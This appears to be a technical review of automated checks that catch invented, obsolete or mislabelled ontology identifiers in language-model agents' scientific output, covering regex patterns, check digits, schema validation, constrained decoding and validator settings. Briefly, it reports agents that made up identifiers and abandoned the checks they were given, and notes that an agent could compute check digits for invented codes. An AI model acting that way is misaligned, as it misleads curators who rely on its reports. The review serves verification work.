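# Automated checks for fabricated and mislabelled terms in the structured scientific output of language-model agents

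## Ontology terms, identifiers and the errors language models make in them

An ontology is a controlled vocabulary for a field of knowledge. Each concept in it has a fixed identifier, an official name, a definition and stated relations to other concepts. Biologists and physicians use ontologies so that separate databases describe the same thing in the same way. The Gene Ontology (GO) covers what gene products do and where in the cell they do it, and the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) covers the signs and symptoms of human disease. Groups of experts built GO and similar resources over years of drafting and peer review (Manda, 2025, *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research*). Researchers use GO to work out which biological processes underlie an experimental result, and clinicians use HPO to describe patients and narrow down a diagnosis.

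For a long time, trained curators connected data to the vocabulary by reading papers one at a time. Language-model agents, which are language models that work in steps using tools such as file search, database lookup and scripts, now do part of this work. Their low cost is a strong incentive to use them. Balhoff and Lapp (2026), in *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes*, estimated that describing one anatomical trait costs between $7.41 and $54.35 in curators' time, against $0.26 to $0.43 for the two best agents they tested. But language models also write identifiers that belong to no term or to the wrong one, a mistake that a curator picking terms from a menu has little chance to make. Programs can catch many of these mistakes automatically, though how many depends on the kind of mistake.

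### A term and an annotation

Each entry in an ontology is a term. The documentation of LinkML, a language for defining the structure of data records, uses the Gene Ontology (GO) term for the cell cycle as an example. Its identifier is GO:0007049, where the prefix names the ontology and the number identifies the term. Its label, or official name, is "cell cycle". It also has synonyms, such as "cell division cycle", and a parent term, "biological process". All the terms below a parent form a branch. GO has three main branches: biological processes, molecular functions and cellular components.

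The designers deliberately used meaningless numbers, so nothing in 0007049 refers to cell division. Scientists rename concepts as their understanding changes, and an identifier based on the old name would go out of date, while a meaningless number can stay with the concept. Related terms do not get related numbers either. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) uses kidney development (GO:0001822) and kidney morphogenesis (GO:0060993) to illustrate that nobody could work out the number from the name. The disadvantage is that readers cannot spot a wrong identifier just by looking at it.

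An annotation links a piece of text or data to a term. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, break the job into five steps, with the sentence "The patient was ataxic" as their example (an ataxic patient has poorly coordinated movements). The annotator notices that the sentence contains a symptom, extracts the word "ataxic", decides that HPO is the right ontology, converts the word to the official name "Ataxia", and writes down the identifier, HP:0001251. The structured record that comes out might look like this:

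```
phrase:   ataxic
term:
  id:     HP:0001251
  label:  Ataxia
```

Balhoff and Lapp's agents wrote a more elaborate version, with a ten-column table row for each statement about an animal's anatomy, but they also paired every identifier with its label. The label is valuable for checking a model's work because it is a separate record of the intended term, even though any database could fill in the label from the identifier.

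### Kinds of error

The table shows the ways in which a record like this one can go wrong.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Malformed identifier | HP:1251 for ataxia, where HPO identifiers have seven digits |
| Nonexistent identifier | HP: followed by seven digits that HPO has never assigned to a term |
| Real identifier with the wrong label | HP:0001337 beside the label "Ataxia", when HP:0001337 is Tremor |
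| Obsolete term | An identifier that HPO once used and has since withdrawn, sometimes with a stated replacement |
| Term from the wrong branch | GO:0005634, Nucleus, which is a part of the cell, in a field reserved for biological processes |
| Valid term that does not fit the text | HP:0001337 with its correct label, Tremor, for a patient whose notes mention only ataxia |

The same slip can fall in different rows of this table by chance. For example, the identifier for ataxia is HP:0001251, and HP:0001250 is Seizure. A model that writes 0 instead of 1 as the last digit names a different and serious symptom, and the error passes an existence check, which tests only whether an identifier is present in the ontology. If the record also carries the label "Ataxia", a program can detect the mismatch. Without the label, a database would show only that the patient has seizures.

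The last row is the only one whose record is valid by the ontology's own standards, so the error can be found only by reading the source text. The wrong term is often closely related to the correct one. In a test reported in *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model matched a phrase about lack of sleep to "Sleep disturbance" when the reference answer was the narrower term "Insomnia".

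### Recall from memory

A language model writes text one token (a word, or a fragment of a word or number) at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. It assembles an identifier from these pieces, so it can produce one that does not exist. Older programs for this task picked from a fixed list of terms and could not return an identifier outside it.

To generate an HPO identifier, a model relies on two patterns in its training text: the format of identifiers and the pairing of each identifier with a term. The format is far easier to learn, because every HPO identifier in the text shows the same prefix, colon and seven digits, usually with a few leading zeros. The model can learn that "Ataxia" is HP:0001251 only from passages where the two occur together. It can therefore reproduce the format perfectly for a term whose identifier rarely appeared in that text, and the result looks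 exactly like a correct identifier.

Hier and colleagues asked two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, for the identifiers of 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 terms from GO's cellular-component branch. The models had no search tool and no copy of the ontology. The prompt supplied the identifier format ("HP:1234567"), so malformed answers were unlikely and the test measured whether the models could match each term to its identifier. Both models failed to do so for the great majority of terms.

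| | HPO | GO cellular component |
|---|---|---|
| Terms tested | 18,988 | 4,023 |
| GPT-4o, correct | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, correct | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Average appearances of the term's name in PubMed Central | 30,903 | 3,962 |
| Average appearances of its identifier in PubMed Central | 1.1 | 9.9 |
| Average uses in curated annotations | 14.1 | 209.4 |
| Terms with no such use | 40.4% | 54.4% |

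PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers, is used here as a proxy for the models' training data, which only the companies can inspect. The two rows on its contents are the most informative in the table. Papers mention the names of HPO terms nearly eight times as often as the names of GO terms, yet the models did about half as well on HPO. Papers print GO identifiers about nine times as often as HPO identifiers. Seeing the identifiers therefore seems to help a model, and familiarity with the names does not make up for not seeing them.

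The same pattern held within each ontology. Hier and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a correct answer from nine features of each term. The strongest predictors were how often curators had used the term to annotate a disease or protein, how often its identifier appeared in papers, and whether anyone had used it at all. The length of the term's name and its depth in the hierarchy contributed little. For terms that no curator had used, which Hier and colleagues call "ontology deserts", the models gave the right identifier 0.3% of the time in HPO and 0.4% in GO.

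Using these features, the regression correctly classified 93% to 95% of HPO terms as successes or failures, but a rule that always predicted failure would score about 91%. A better measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the regression ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On HPO, this was 0.94 for Llama and 0.95 for GPT-4o, so the features separate the two groups well. At the usual cutoff, however, the regression identified fewer than half of the HPO terms that the models got right.

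Hier and colleagues were surprised to find that models were much more likely to reproduce HPO identifiers correctly when they began with three zeros. The effect was negligible in GO. They suggest that the models' tokenizers split these numbers into regular chunks that are easier to reproduce. The age of the terms may be a simpler explanation. HPO broadly gave its low numbers to its earliest terms, which have had longer to spread through web pages and databases that the PubMed Central counts do not cover. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

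Bombieri and colleagues tested recall of identifiers from different vocabularies and also found that it depended on exposure. Their article appeared in the December 2026 issue of its journal, but they tested considerably older models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the small open model Pythia-12B. GPT-4 did best throughout. It recalled 37.5% of the identifiers tested from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and 12.7% of those from GO. It recalled only 1.3% for Uberon, an ontology of animal anatomy, and 0.7% for a sample from the general knowledge base Wikidata.

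To measure exposure, the team counted web pages containing both the label and the identifier, and sorted the terms into 50 groups by that count. Across the groups, GPT-4's average accuracy on GO rose with web frequency (a rank correlation of 0.98). It made no errors in some of the most frequent groups and got almost nothing right in the least frequent ones. A correlation between group averages hides variation among individual terms, so it does not show that web frequency determines whether GPT-4 gets a given term right.

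Bombieri and colleagues looked up every incorrect identifier to see whether it existed. Of GPT-4's wrong answers on GO, only 7.6% were nonexistent. The rest were real GO identifiers that belong to other terms, so an existence check would have caught only about one error in thirteen. The nonexistent share was 30.2% on ICD-10 and 15.9% on Uberon. GPT-4 also often gave the same identifier for different labels, returning only 12,308 different identifiers for 42,854 different GO labels.

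Can a user tell from the outside whether a model has memorised a pair? The same study tried asking repeatedly. If M requests produce U different answers, the authors score the stability of the prediction as

PI = 1 − (U − 1)/(M − 1),

which is 1 when every answer is the same and 0 when every answer differs. Repeating an identical prompt at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, was useless, because models gave the same wrong identifier again and again. Varying the temperature or translating the prompt into other languages worked better. For GPT-3.5 on GO, stability under those changes correlated with accuracy at 0.95 and 0.85 across the frequency groups. An answer that survives rewording is therefore likelier to be right, but looking the identifier up is cheaper and settles the question.

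Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, tested whether more training would correct errors that may come from lack of exposure. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller relative of the 405B model. For each vocabulary, they trained the model on 600 pairs of term and identifier, each phrased in five ways, then tested it on those pairs and on 600 held-back pairs of similar frequency. The model memorized some of the trained pairs, but this did not carry over to the others. On HPO, it newly answered 20.7% of the trained pairs correctly and 0.2% of the held-back ones. On GO, the gains were 42.8% and 1.2%, but the model also got 1.3% of the held-back pairs wrong that it had answered correctly before training, so it made no net gain on them. After twenty passes through the data, it still had not learned most of the HPO pairs it was trained on.

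Human genes allow a direct comparison between identifiers and readable names, because the committee that names them gives each gene both a meaningless number and a readable symbol. The gene for tumor protein p53, for example, is both HGNC:11998 and TP53. Without extra training, GPT-4o produced the right symbol for 98.7% of gene names and the right number for 8.5%. Training Llama on symbols also helped somewhat with genes held back from training, as 8.2% of their symbols went from wrong to right and 4.3% from right to wrong. Part of the gap between symbols and numbers must come from exposure, since the symbols appeared in PubMed Central thousands of times on average and the numbers about once. But exposure does not explain the improvement on held-back genes. For those, the model could use the resemblance between a gene's name and its symbol, which the numbers lack.

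The study also asked GPT-4o for the names of terms given only their identifiers. It got none right for HPO and 17.0% for GO, so it could not have checked its own HPO identifiers from memory.

### Newer models

All three studies tested models without tools, and those models have since been replaced. The studies explain where the errors come from, but their percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent does. The best measurement on newer models is in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 hospital discharge summaries and asked for identifiers from SNOMED CT, a large clinical ontology. Even these are no longer the latest models, and the researchers prompted for direct answers because they had found that extended reasoning lowered accuracy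 on this task.

When the models worked from memory, 10.9% to 19.3% of the identifiers they wrote did not exist in the edition of SNOMED CT that the authors used. When each distinct identifier was counted only once, the range was 19.5% to 55.0%. The second range is higher because most nonexistent identifiers appeared only a few times each, while the models repeated some correct ones very often. Many correct identifiers were also rare, so rarity is not a useful warning sign.

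In one version of the test, the authors marked the phrases in advance, so the models only had to supply the identifiers. The published rates for that version are enough for a full breakdown, in which the middle column is calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Nonexistent identifier | Real identifier, but not the reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
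| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |

By this count, an existence check would have caught between a fifth and a third of the wrong answers. The middle column probably overstates the errors. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells software for this task, and they produced many of the reference answers with that software, using a language model to filter its output. A model that chose a slightly broader term than the software did was marked wrong. When they rescored the answers with partial credit for terms close in meaning, Opus's score rose from 12% to 40%, which suggests that many of its wrong answers were close to the reference. The first column does not have this problem, because whether an identifier exists does not depend on the reference answers.

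Nearly all of the nonexistent identifiers were also malformed, because SNOMED CT identifiers end in a check digit, calculated from the digits before it, and the models mostly got that digit wrong. HPO and GO identifiers have no check digit, so invented ones will usually look valid. Obsolete terms accounted for roughly 4% to 5% of the distinct identifiers that the models produced from memory. The models also included identifiers from national and corporate extensions of SNOMED CT, such as those of Britain's National Health Service and the American health company Kaiser Permanente. These are genuine, but whether a check accepts them depends on which edition it uses.

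Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 tended to give identifiers from a different vocabulary. For "MCV", a routine measurement of red blood cells, it sometimes gave 787-2, the correct identifier for that test in LOINC, a vocabulary of laboratory tests and clinical measurements. At other times it gave 33728-7, which in LOINC means the largest dimension of a tumor.

Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept is in clinical notes and how often the models produced a nonexistent identifier for it. This is compatible with the account based on exposure, because frequency in clinical notes measures how often the words appear, not the identifiers. Doctors often write "MCV", for example, but never put a SNOMED CT identifier next to it, and abbreviations for blood tests like this one topped the list of phrases that set off nonexistent identifiers. That fits what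 Hier and colleagues found in HPO, where the names were very common but the numbers were rare. Testing this explanation properly would require a count of the SNOMED CT identifiers themselves, which Born and colleagues did not make.

Smaller reports from medical projects also show that newer models often find the right term name but give the wrong identifier. Shen (2026), in *Generative AI Accelerates Genotype–Phenotype Characterization of a 1600-Case Leigh Syndrome Virtual Cohort*, gave several models the record of one patient with a complicated set of symptoms. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 14 correct HPO terms with their identifiers. ChatGPT-5 also found 14 terms, but two of its identifiers did not exist. A version of Qwen3 small enough to run locally got three of twelve identifiers right. This was a quick trial to choose a model, and one patient is not enough to rank them. *MSeqDR PMD-VR*, which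 describes a registry of 11,000 cases of mitochondrial disease, also reports that models turned free text into correct HPO names but did not always attach the correct identifiers.

The balance between nonexistent and misused identifiers varies with the vocabulary, so no single catch rate for existence checks will hold across ontologies. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, which tested codes for brain operations, reports 18.8 nonexistent codes and 15.6 misused real ones per 100 operations. An existence check would have caught more than half of these errors, compared with one in thirteen for GPT-4 on GO.

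Almost all of these figures describe models answering from memory, but an agent with access to the ontology can look terms up. When Born and colleagues supplied five candidate terms for each phrase, nonexistent identifiers nearly disappeared. The two Claude models produced one each, and GPT-5.2 produced none. Models must still choose the right candidate, which Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did with about 88% accuracy in the HPO tests by Song and colleagues. An agent with access to the ontology may also not use it. Balhoff and Lapp also tried two smaller models on a laptop, with the ontology files and a checking script in the same folder, and found made-up identifiers, abandoned checks and sessions that stopped before the paper was finished.

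## Checking syntax and structure

The checks that need the least computation examine only the form of an agent's output. They need no copy of the ontology and always give the same result for the same output. Of the six kinds of error listed earlier, they reliably detect only malformed identifiers. They also detect faults unrelated to ontologies, such as a missing field or a list where a single value belongs, which can stop a database from loading the record.

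### Identifier patterns

A regular expression is a compact description of a set of strings. For HPO identifiers it is:

```
^HP:[0-9]{7}$
```

The caret and the dollar sign mark the start and end of the string, and the middle part means "HP:" followed by exactly seven digits. A program using this pattern rejects HP:1251, HP_0001251 and "HP:0001251 (Ataxia)". Without the caret and dollar sign, many programs would look for the pattern anywhere in the string and find it inside HP:00012510, which has eight digits.

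Ten million strings fit the pattern for an HPO identifier. Hier and colleagues tested 18,988 HPO terms. If that is close to the whole ontology, only about one in 500 well-formed identifiers belongs to a term.

Patterns also reject correct answers in the wrong notation. Jianru Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, ran three small open models on 320 clinical scenarios and checked their codes against fixed formats. One model wrote CPT_74140 where billing systems use the bare procedure code, 74140. A program can strip a known prefix before it applies the pattern, but it should not fill in missing digits. Padding HP:1251 with zeros happens to give the identifier for ataxia, but padding HP:000125, which has lost its last digit, gives a different identifier that looks valid.

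A badly chosen pattern can reject a correct identifier. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter, so 888_7th_avenue failed, although it was a GPT-5.6 model's faithful rendering of a street address. This problem mostly affects identifiers that a project makes up for its own records, because ontologies assign theirs in a published format.

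### Check digits

Check digits, like the one in SNOMED CT identifiers, let a program detect many invented codes without a database. ORCID iDs, which identify researchers, have sixteen characters, and the last is calculated from the other fifteen by a rule that ORCID publishes. The program starts with a total of zero. For each of the first fifteen digits, it adds the digit to the total and doubles the result. It then divides the final total by 11 and subtracts the remainder from 12. The answer is the check character, except that 10 becomes X, 11 becomes 0 and 12 becomes 1.

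Take 0000-0002-1825-0097, one of ORCID's sample iDs. The seven leading zeros leave the total at zero, and the remaining digits give:

| Digit | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 4 | 10 | 36 | 76 | 162 | 324 | 648 | 1,314 |

Dividing 1,314 by 11 leaves a remainder of 5, and 12 − 5 = 7, which matches the last digit. If a model writes 1826 in place of 1825, the final total becomes 1,330, the remainder is 10 and the check character should be 2. The program rejects the code because it still ends in 7.

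There are eleven possible check characters, and each is correct for about the same share of random digit strings. Whatever check character the model writes, a randomly invented code therefore has about a 1 in 11 chance of passing, so the check catches about 91% of such codes.

CAS Registry Numbers, which identify chemicals, use a simpler rule, which Wambaugh describes in *CAS.checksum*. The other digits are multiplied, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the last digit of the sum of these products must equal the check digit. For 107-07-3, CAS's own example, the sum is 7×1 + 0×2 + 7×3 + 0×4 + 1×5 = 33, which ends in 3 and so matches the check digit. With ten possible check digits, a random code passes one time in ten. The CAS rule also misses some single-digit errors that the ORCID rule would catch. For example, changing 107-07-3 to 107-57-3 adds ten to the sum, so the last digit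 stays the same.

Both rules are suited to catching human typing errors. So is the more elaborate rule for SNOMED CT, which is meant to detect the most common errors in typing and transcription, according to SNOMED's *Check-digit*. The SNOMED CT rule also caught nearly all the nonexistent identifiers in Born and colleagues' test. However, an agent that can run scripts could calculate a correct check digit for an invented code, and the rule would then not catch it.

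Check digits cause almost no false alarms because a correctly copied code always passes, but they cannot detect a real code used for the wrong concept.

### Schema validation

A schema sets out which fields a record has and what each may contain. Suppose that the schema for the ataxia record requires a `term` field with an `id` and a `label` inside it, and an agent writes this:

```
phrase:   ataxic
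term:     HP:0001251 (Ataxia)
```

A curator would immediately understand an identifier stored under another name, but a program looking for `id` would not find it. Shen's validator checks in turn that each required field is present and has the right type (text, number, or true/false). It then checks the value against any list of permitted values, pattern or numerical range that the schema sets for that field. For each violation, it reports the field and the broken rule. According to *Agentic Biomedical Curation*, the validator for DisMech, a database of disease mechanisms that agents help to write, also checks that identifiers have the right prefix for their field and that fields meant for one value do not hold several.

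In Shen's test, 106 of 960 outputs failed. Of these, 54 had a value outside the permitted list, 48 broke a pattern, two had a value of the wrong type and two had a number out of range. None lacked a required field. Many of the rejected values made medical sense. For example, "BD" and "BID" both mean twice a day, but the list contained only "BID", the American abbreviation. Shen did not check whether the diagnoses and treatments were right.

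Verma's study is larger and covers more recent models. Nine OpenAI and Anthropic models were asked to answer questions in JSON, a text format for structured data, following a schema in the prompt. Their answers failed validation in 1,126 of 3,997 attempts, or 28.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the failures, and without it the rate was 9.3%. The three GPT-5.6 models failed 3.5% to 5.3% of the time.

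The most common failure was trivial. In 681 cases, the model wrapped the JSON in Markdown code fences, so a strict parser could not read it. Yet when Verma removed the fences, only 48% of those outputs were valid. The rest had a second fault, usually a text that was too long, that did not appear in the original error message. Counting only the first error in each output can therefore give a misleading picture of what is wrong.

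Length limits caused 18 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures on the main schema. Some of the overlong texts were 251 to 315 characters long, against a limit of 250. All 18 outputs passed when Verma rechecked them against higher limits. The failures were false alarms if the database doesn't need the original limits.

Schemas can also be too lenient. Verma used Pydantic, a popular validation library, with its default settings, which ignore fields that the schema does not define. If `label` is optional, an agent that misspells it as `lable` gets no error, and a later label check has no label to compare. A schema for ontology terms should require the label and forbid unknown fields.

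### Parsing composed expressions

Some concepts have no term of their own, so annotators build them from several terms. Ohlsen, Hofer and Ingenerf (2025) point out in *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* that SNOMED CT lists 1,575 metals but only 43 allergies to specific metals. To record an allergy to a cobalt-chromium alloy, a coder uses a formal grammar to combine the general term for metal allergy with the term for the alloy. Other ontologies use logical class expressions, which join terms with words such as "and", "or" and "some".

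A parser reads such an expression from left to right and tries to build a tree from it according to the grammar. For brackets, it is enough to keep a count, adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. The count must never fall below zero and must end at zero. In the simplified expression

```
enlarged and (femur or tibia
```

it ends at one, so a bracket is missing. The parser cannot tell where the bracket should go. If an agent repairs the expression as `(enlarged and femur) or tibia`, it parses correctly, but it now covers every tibia, enlarged or not.

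Ohlsen and colleagues checked 136 different composed expressions from medical history forms and found 18 invalid. A grammar check alone could have caught at most four: two with faulty grouping, one with an illegal character and one with an incomplete code. Detecting the other 14 required knowledge of SNOMED CT itself, such as which values belong with which attributes. These expressions predate the use of agents for such work, so the proportions may differ for language models.

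### Constrained decoding

All these checks run after the model has written something. Constrained decoding enforces the structure while it writes. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score at each step, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the intervention: from the schema and the text so far, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid result, and it sets the scores of all others to minus infinity. If z is a token's score and M is the set of permitted tokens, the probability of a permitted token t becomes

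p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over all s in M,

and every other token has probability zero. After "HP:000125", with one digit to go, the model can write only a digit. After that digit, it can only close the field.

The formula also shows why the method guarantees valid structure but not correct content. For any two permitted tokens a and b, the constraint leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged at exp(z_a − z_b). If a model gives 0 a higher probability than 1 as the last digit, and so writes the identifier for seizures instead of the one for ataxia, 0 remains more probable under the constraint. The constraint can also create an error. If a model would have written "no matching term" but the schema permits only an identifier, the model has to produce one. Allowing an empty value avoids this.

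Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding on five small models and 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema without it, and all of them did with it. Some content also improved, because models that had written prices as text now wrote them as numbers. But when a task called for a web search and an email, the smallest model still requested only the search, which the schema allowed. Another model requested both but filled the email body with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

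Output can have a valid structure and still be wrong most of the time. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that take customers' orders, reports 100% valid structure for three models whose output was constrained, but Gemma 2 2B got 2.0% of orders right, Llama 3.1 8B got 36.0% and GPT-OSS 120B got 81.3%. The largest model did about as well without the constraint, at 83.0%.

Constraints can help with content when they carry more information. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that, on 99 tasks with known answers, exact matches were most common when the decoder enforced each task's own schema, less common when it enforced only the general rules of JSON, and least common with no constraint. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) separates constraints on format from constraints on the possible answers. For an ontology, a constraint on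 answers could limit the model to a list of every real identifier, so that it could not invent one but could still pick the wrong one.

A validator is still needed when constrained decoding is used. Constrained decoding cannot enforce some rules that compare one field with another, as Verma notes. It also covers only text the model writes directly under the constraint, and an agent may instead create its records by running a script.

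The identifier GO:9999999 shows what all of this lets through. LinkML's *Schema Validation Reference* uses it as an example of a term that a lookup fails to find. Consider this record:

```
term:
  id:     GO:9999999
  label:  cell cycle
```

The GO identifier has the right prefix and seven digits, and both fields contain text. GO identifiers have no check digit to test, and a decoder constrained by the pattern could still have produced this one. Finding the problem requires a comparison with the ontology.

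### How many errors are structural

The DisMech team writes in *Agentic Biomedical Curation* that schema validation catches the largest class of agent errors, because agents "routinely emit the right idea in the wrong shape". The team bases this on experience and has not yet done the counts it plans. DisMech's checks run in sequence and stop at the first failure, so a record with both a missing field and an invented term is first reported as a structural error, which makes that class look larger.

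Two studies report error rates for other tasks. *GGC* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to turn questions about films into database queries, and 21% of its wrong queries had syntax errors. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to translate 443 university rules into logical formulas. The model failed to produce a well-formed formula for 92 of them. Of the 351 well-formed formulas, 177 used names that did not exactly match the project's vocabulary, although a program later matched 130 of these to the vocabulary.

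*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts into JSON. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 46.9% of its answers were correct in every field. The last two rows of the table come from dividing the rate of schema failures by the rate of imperfect answers.

| Study | Output | Structural share of the errors found |
|---|---|---|
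| Yang and colleagues | Database queries | 21% |
| Kaewsawee and colleagues | Logical formulas | 34% |
| Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | JSON records | About 1% |
| Singh and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | JSON records | About 12% |

The shares are not strictly comparable. Singh and colleagues required exact matches, which lowers the structural share because "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American". Kaewsawee and colleagues' figure leaves out formulas that used the right names but misstated the rule, which raises the share.

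Model size and familiarity with the format also matter. In *LLMStructBench* (2026), the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model often left out required fields, while the largest still put a wrong value in at least one field in about half of the tests. *CP-SynC* (2026) reports that syntax errors were the most common in MiniZinc, a specialised language for describing constraint problems, and suggests that models know the language less well. Agents may also be less familiar with a large custom schema such as DisMech's, so the team's impression could be right for its own database even though content errors are more common in most of these studies.

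## Checking that an identifier exists and is not obsolete

A lookup in the Gene Ontology (GO) shows that GO:9999999 is invented, but it does not catch real identifiers that belong to other terms, which made up most of GPT-4's errors on GO. A lookup that finds nothing is strong evidence of an error, provided that the program searched the right source and the search worked. Many existence checks fail because one of these conditions was not met.

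### The lookup

DisMech and several other databases use LinkML's term validator. To check an identifier such as GO:0007049, the validator splits it at the colon and uses the prefix, GO, to choose a source. It reads the source through the Ontology Access Kit (OAK), a software library that gives programs a single way to query many ontologies.

According to LinkML's *Ontology Access*, the default source is a local copy of the whole ontology, which OAK downloads on first use. The copy is usually 100 megabytes to 1 gigabyte. Lookups are fast and consistent, but someone has to update the copy. For some or all prefixes, a project can instead use the Ontology Lookup Service (OLS), which the European Bioinformatics Institute runs online. OLS always has the latest versions and needs no download, but it is slower, limits the number of requests and is sometimes unavailable.

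The validator then requests the label that belongs to the identifier. What comes back can mean several different things:

| Response | Correct interpretation |
|---|---|
| A label | The term exists |
| A label and a mark of withdrawal | The term exists but is obsolete |
| "Not found" (HTTP status 404 from OLS) | The identifier does not exist in this source |
| A timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests | Unable to tell |
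| No response, because the program has no source for the prefix | Unable to tell |

The last two rows cause the most trouble because many programs have only two possible results, pass and fail. LinkML's validator has a third for connection problems. According to LinkML's *CLI Reference*, the validator retries a failed lookup twice by default, waiting one second and then two. If the service is still unavailable, it stops and returns exit code 2, for "unable to validate". Code 0 means that it found no errors, and code 1 usually means that it found some. Stopping prevents the validator from reporting every later term as missing, but the outage also holds up files whose terms are all stored locally.

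The program that runs the validator must handle codes 1 and 2 differently. During an outage, a program that checks only for code 1 would let unchecked records through, and one that treats both codes alike would tell the agent that its terms are wrong. The agent might then replace correct identifiers with incorrect ones. The program should instead wait and retry, or use a local copy.

These checks are harder to apply when the authoritative source has no good programming interface, or when its data are very new or change quickly, according to AI4Curation, a project that publishes advice on using AI in curation.

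### Strict and lenient modes

In its default strict mode, LinkML's validator reports an error if an identifier is missing from its ontology. Lenient mode omits this test. LinkML's *How-To* shows the difference with GO:9999999 in a field reserved for biological processes. Both modes report an error because the term is not a biological process, but only strict mode reports another because the term does not exist.

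In this example, the invented term GO:9999999 fails in both strict and lenient mode, but only because the field has a branch restriction. A schema can make that restriction optional. LinkML's *Binding Validation Reference* explains that the validator then skips the branch test but still tests for existence in strict mode. In lenient mode, neither test would run on the term.

Lenient mode can make sense for a project whose curators use terms that an ontology has accepted but not yet released. For agents' output, it removes the most important test, which is whether the identifier exists. The setting names are also easy to misunderstand. The validator's separate `--strict` option makes a run fail on warnings as well as errors, but it does not restore the existence test. A project that sets both `--lenient` and `--strict` will therefore reject records for minor warnings without checking that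 their identifiers exist.

### Unknown prefixes

An agent might write HPO:9999999, using the ontology's common abbreviation instead of its official prefix, HP. Both the prefix and the number are wrong, yet this identifier may be more likely to pass the check than HP:9999999, in which only the number is wrong.

A project can give the validator a configuration file that lists a source for each prefix. According to LinkML's *Configuration*, the validator then checks only terms with the listed prefixes. It names any other prefixes at the end of the run but does not report an error for their terms. The validator therefore does not look up an identifier with a misspelled prefix, unless the field has a rule about which prefixes or terms it may contain.

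Skipping unknown prefixes is reasonable for a laboratory's internal codes, which no public ontology contains, but it is a poor default for agents, which can invent a prefix as easily as a number. A Mapping Commons validator for files that match terms across vocabularies reports a missing prefix as an error. The tool in Bioregistry's *Validation CLI* checks prefixes and suggests corrections where it can, such as "nfdi.core" for "nfdicore". A project can also list the internal prefixes to skip and treat every other unknown prefix as an error. DisMech partly does this with a script that, according to LinkML, treats the validator's warnings as fatal.

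LinkML's documentation is inconsistent about unlisted prefixes. The *How-To* says that a missing configuration entry can cause valid terms to come back as "not found", which would be a false alarm instead of a silent pass. The safest way to learn what a given set-up does is to test it with planted errors. For automated reasoning over research data, FIZ Karlsruhe's *Graph Metadata* recommends inserting a statement known to be bad and confirming that the check still catches it before trusting a clean result. For an existence check, one invented identifier with a real prefix and another with an invented prefix would be enough.

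### Why a general graph validator can miss an invented term

Many scientific databases store their data as RDF, a format that represents data as statements with a subject, a property and a value. The usual tool for validating RDF is SHACL, a language that the web-standards body W3C adopted in 2017. A SHACL validator does not by itself reject terms that do not exist.

A SHACL rule, or shape, has a target, which is the set of items that it applies to, and a list of constraints on them. Consider this record, in which "a" introduces the type of the item:

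```
ex:record1  a            ex:Annotation ;
            ex:process   GO:0007049 ;
            ex:location  GO:9999999 .
```

Suppose the only shape targets items of type `ex:Annotation` and requires each to have exactly one `ex:process`. The validator finds the record and counts one process. It doesn't check `ex:location`, because no constraint mentions it. Under the specification, validation covers only the items in a shape's target, and the report must give the result "conforms" if it contains no violations. The record therefore conforms even though it contains an invented term.

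A misspelled type is a more serious error. If an agent writes `ex:Anotation`, the record is no longer in the shape's target, so even `ex:process` goes unchecked. The result is still "conforms", as it would be for a record that passed every constraint. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a draft of the next version, keeps this approach.

SHACL has an option to "close" a shape so that it rejects any property not on a list. This would flag `ex:location` above, but it would do so even if the value were a real term. It would not catch the misspelled type, because the closed shape would not apply to that record either.

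A project that knows which fields to cover can write an existence check in SHACL. Ontology files declare each term to be a class, so a constraint on `ex:location` could require its value to be declared as a class in the data, and GO:9999999 would fail. The project must load GO together with the record, or correct terms would fail too. According to the draft, validators do not follow import links in the data, so the project has to supply each ontology explicitly. Obsolete terms would pass because their entries remain in the file as classes. An invented term would also pass if the agent's own output declared it to be a class.

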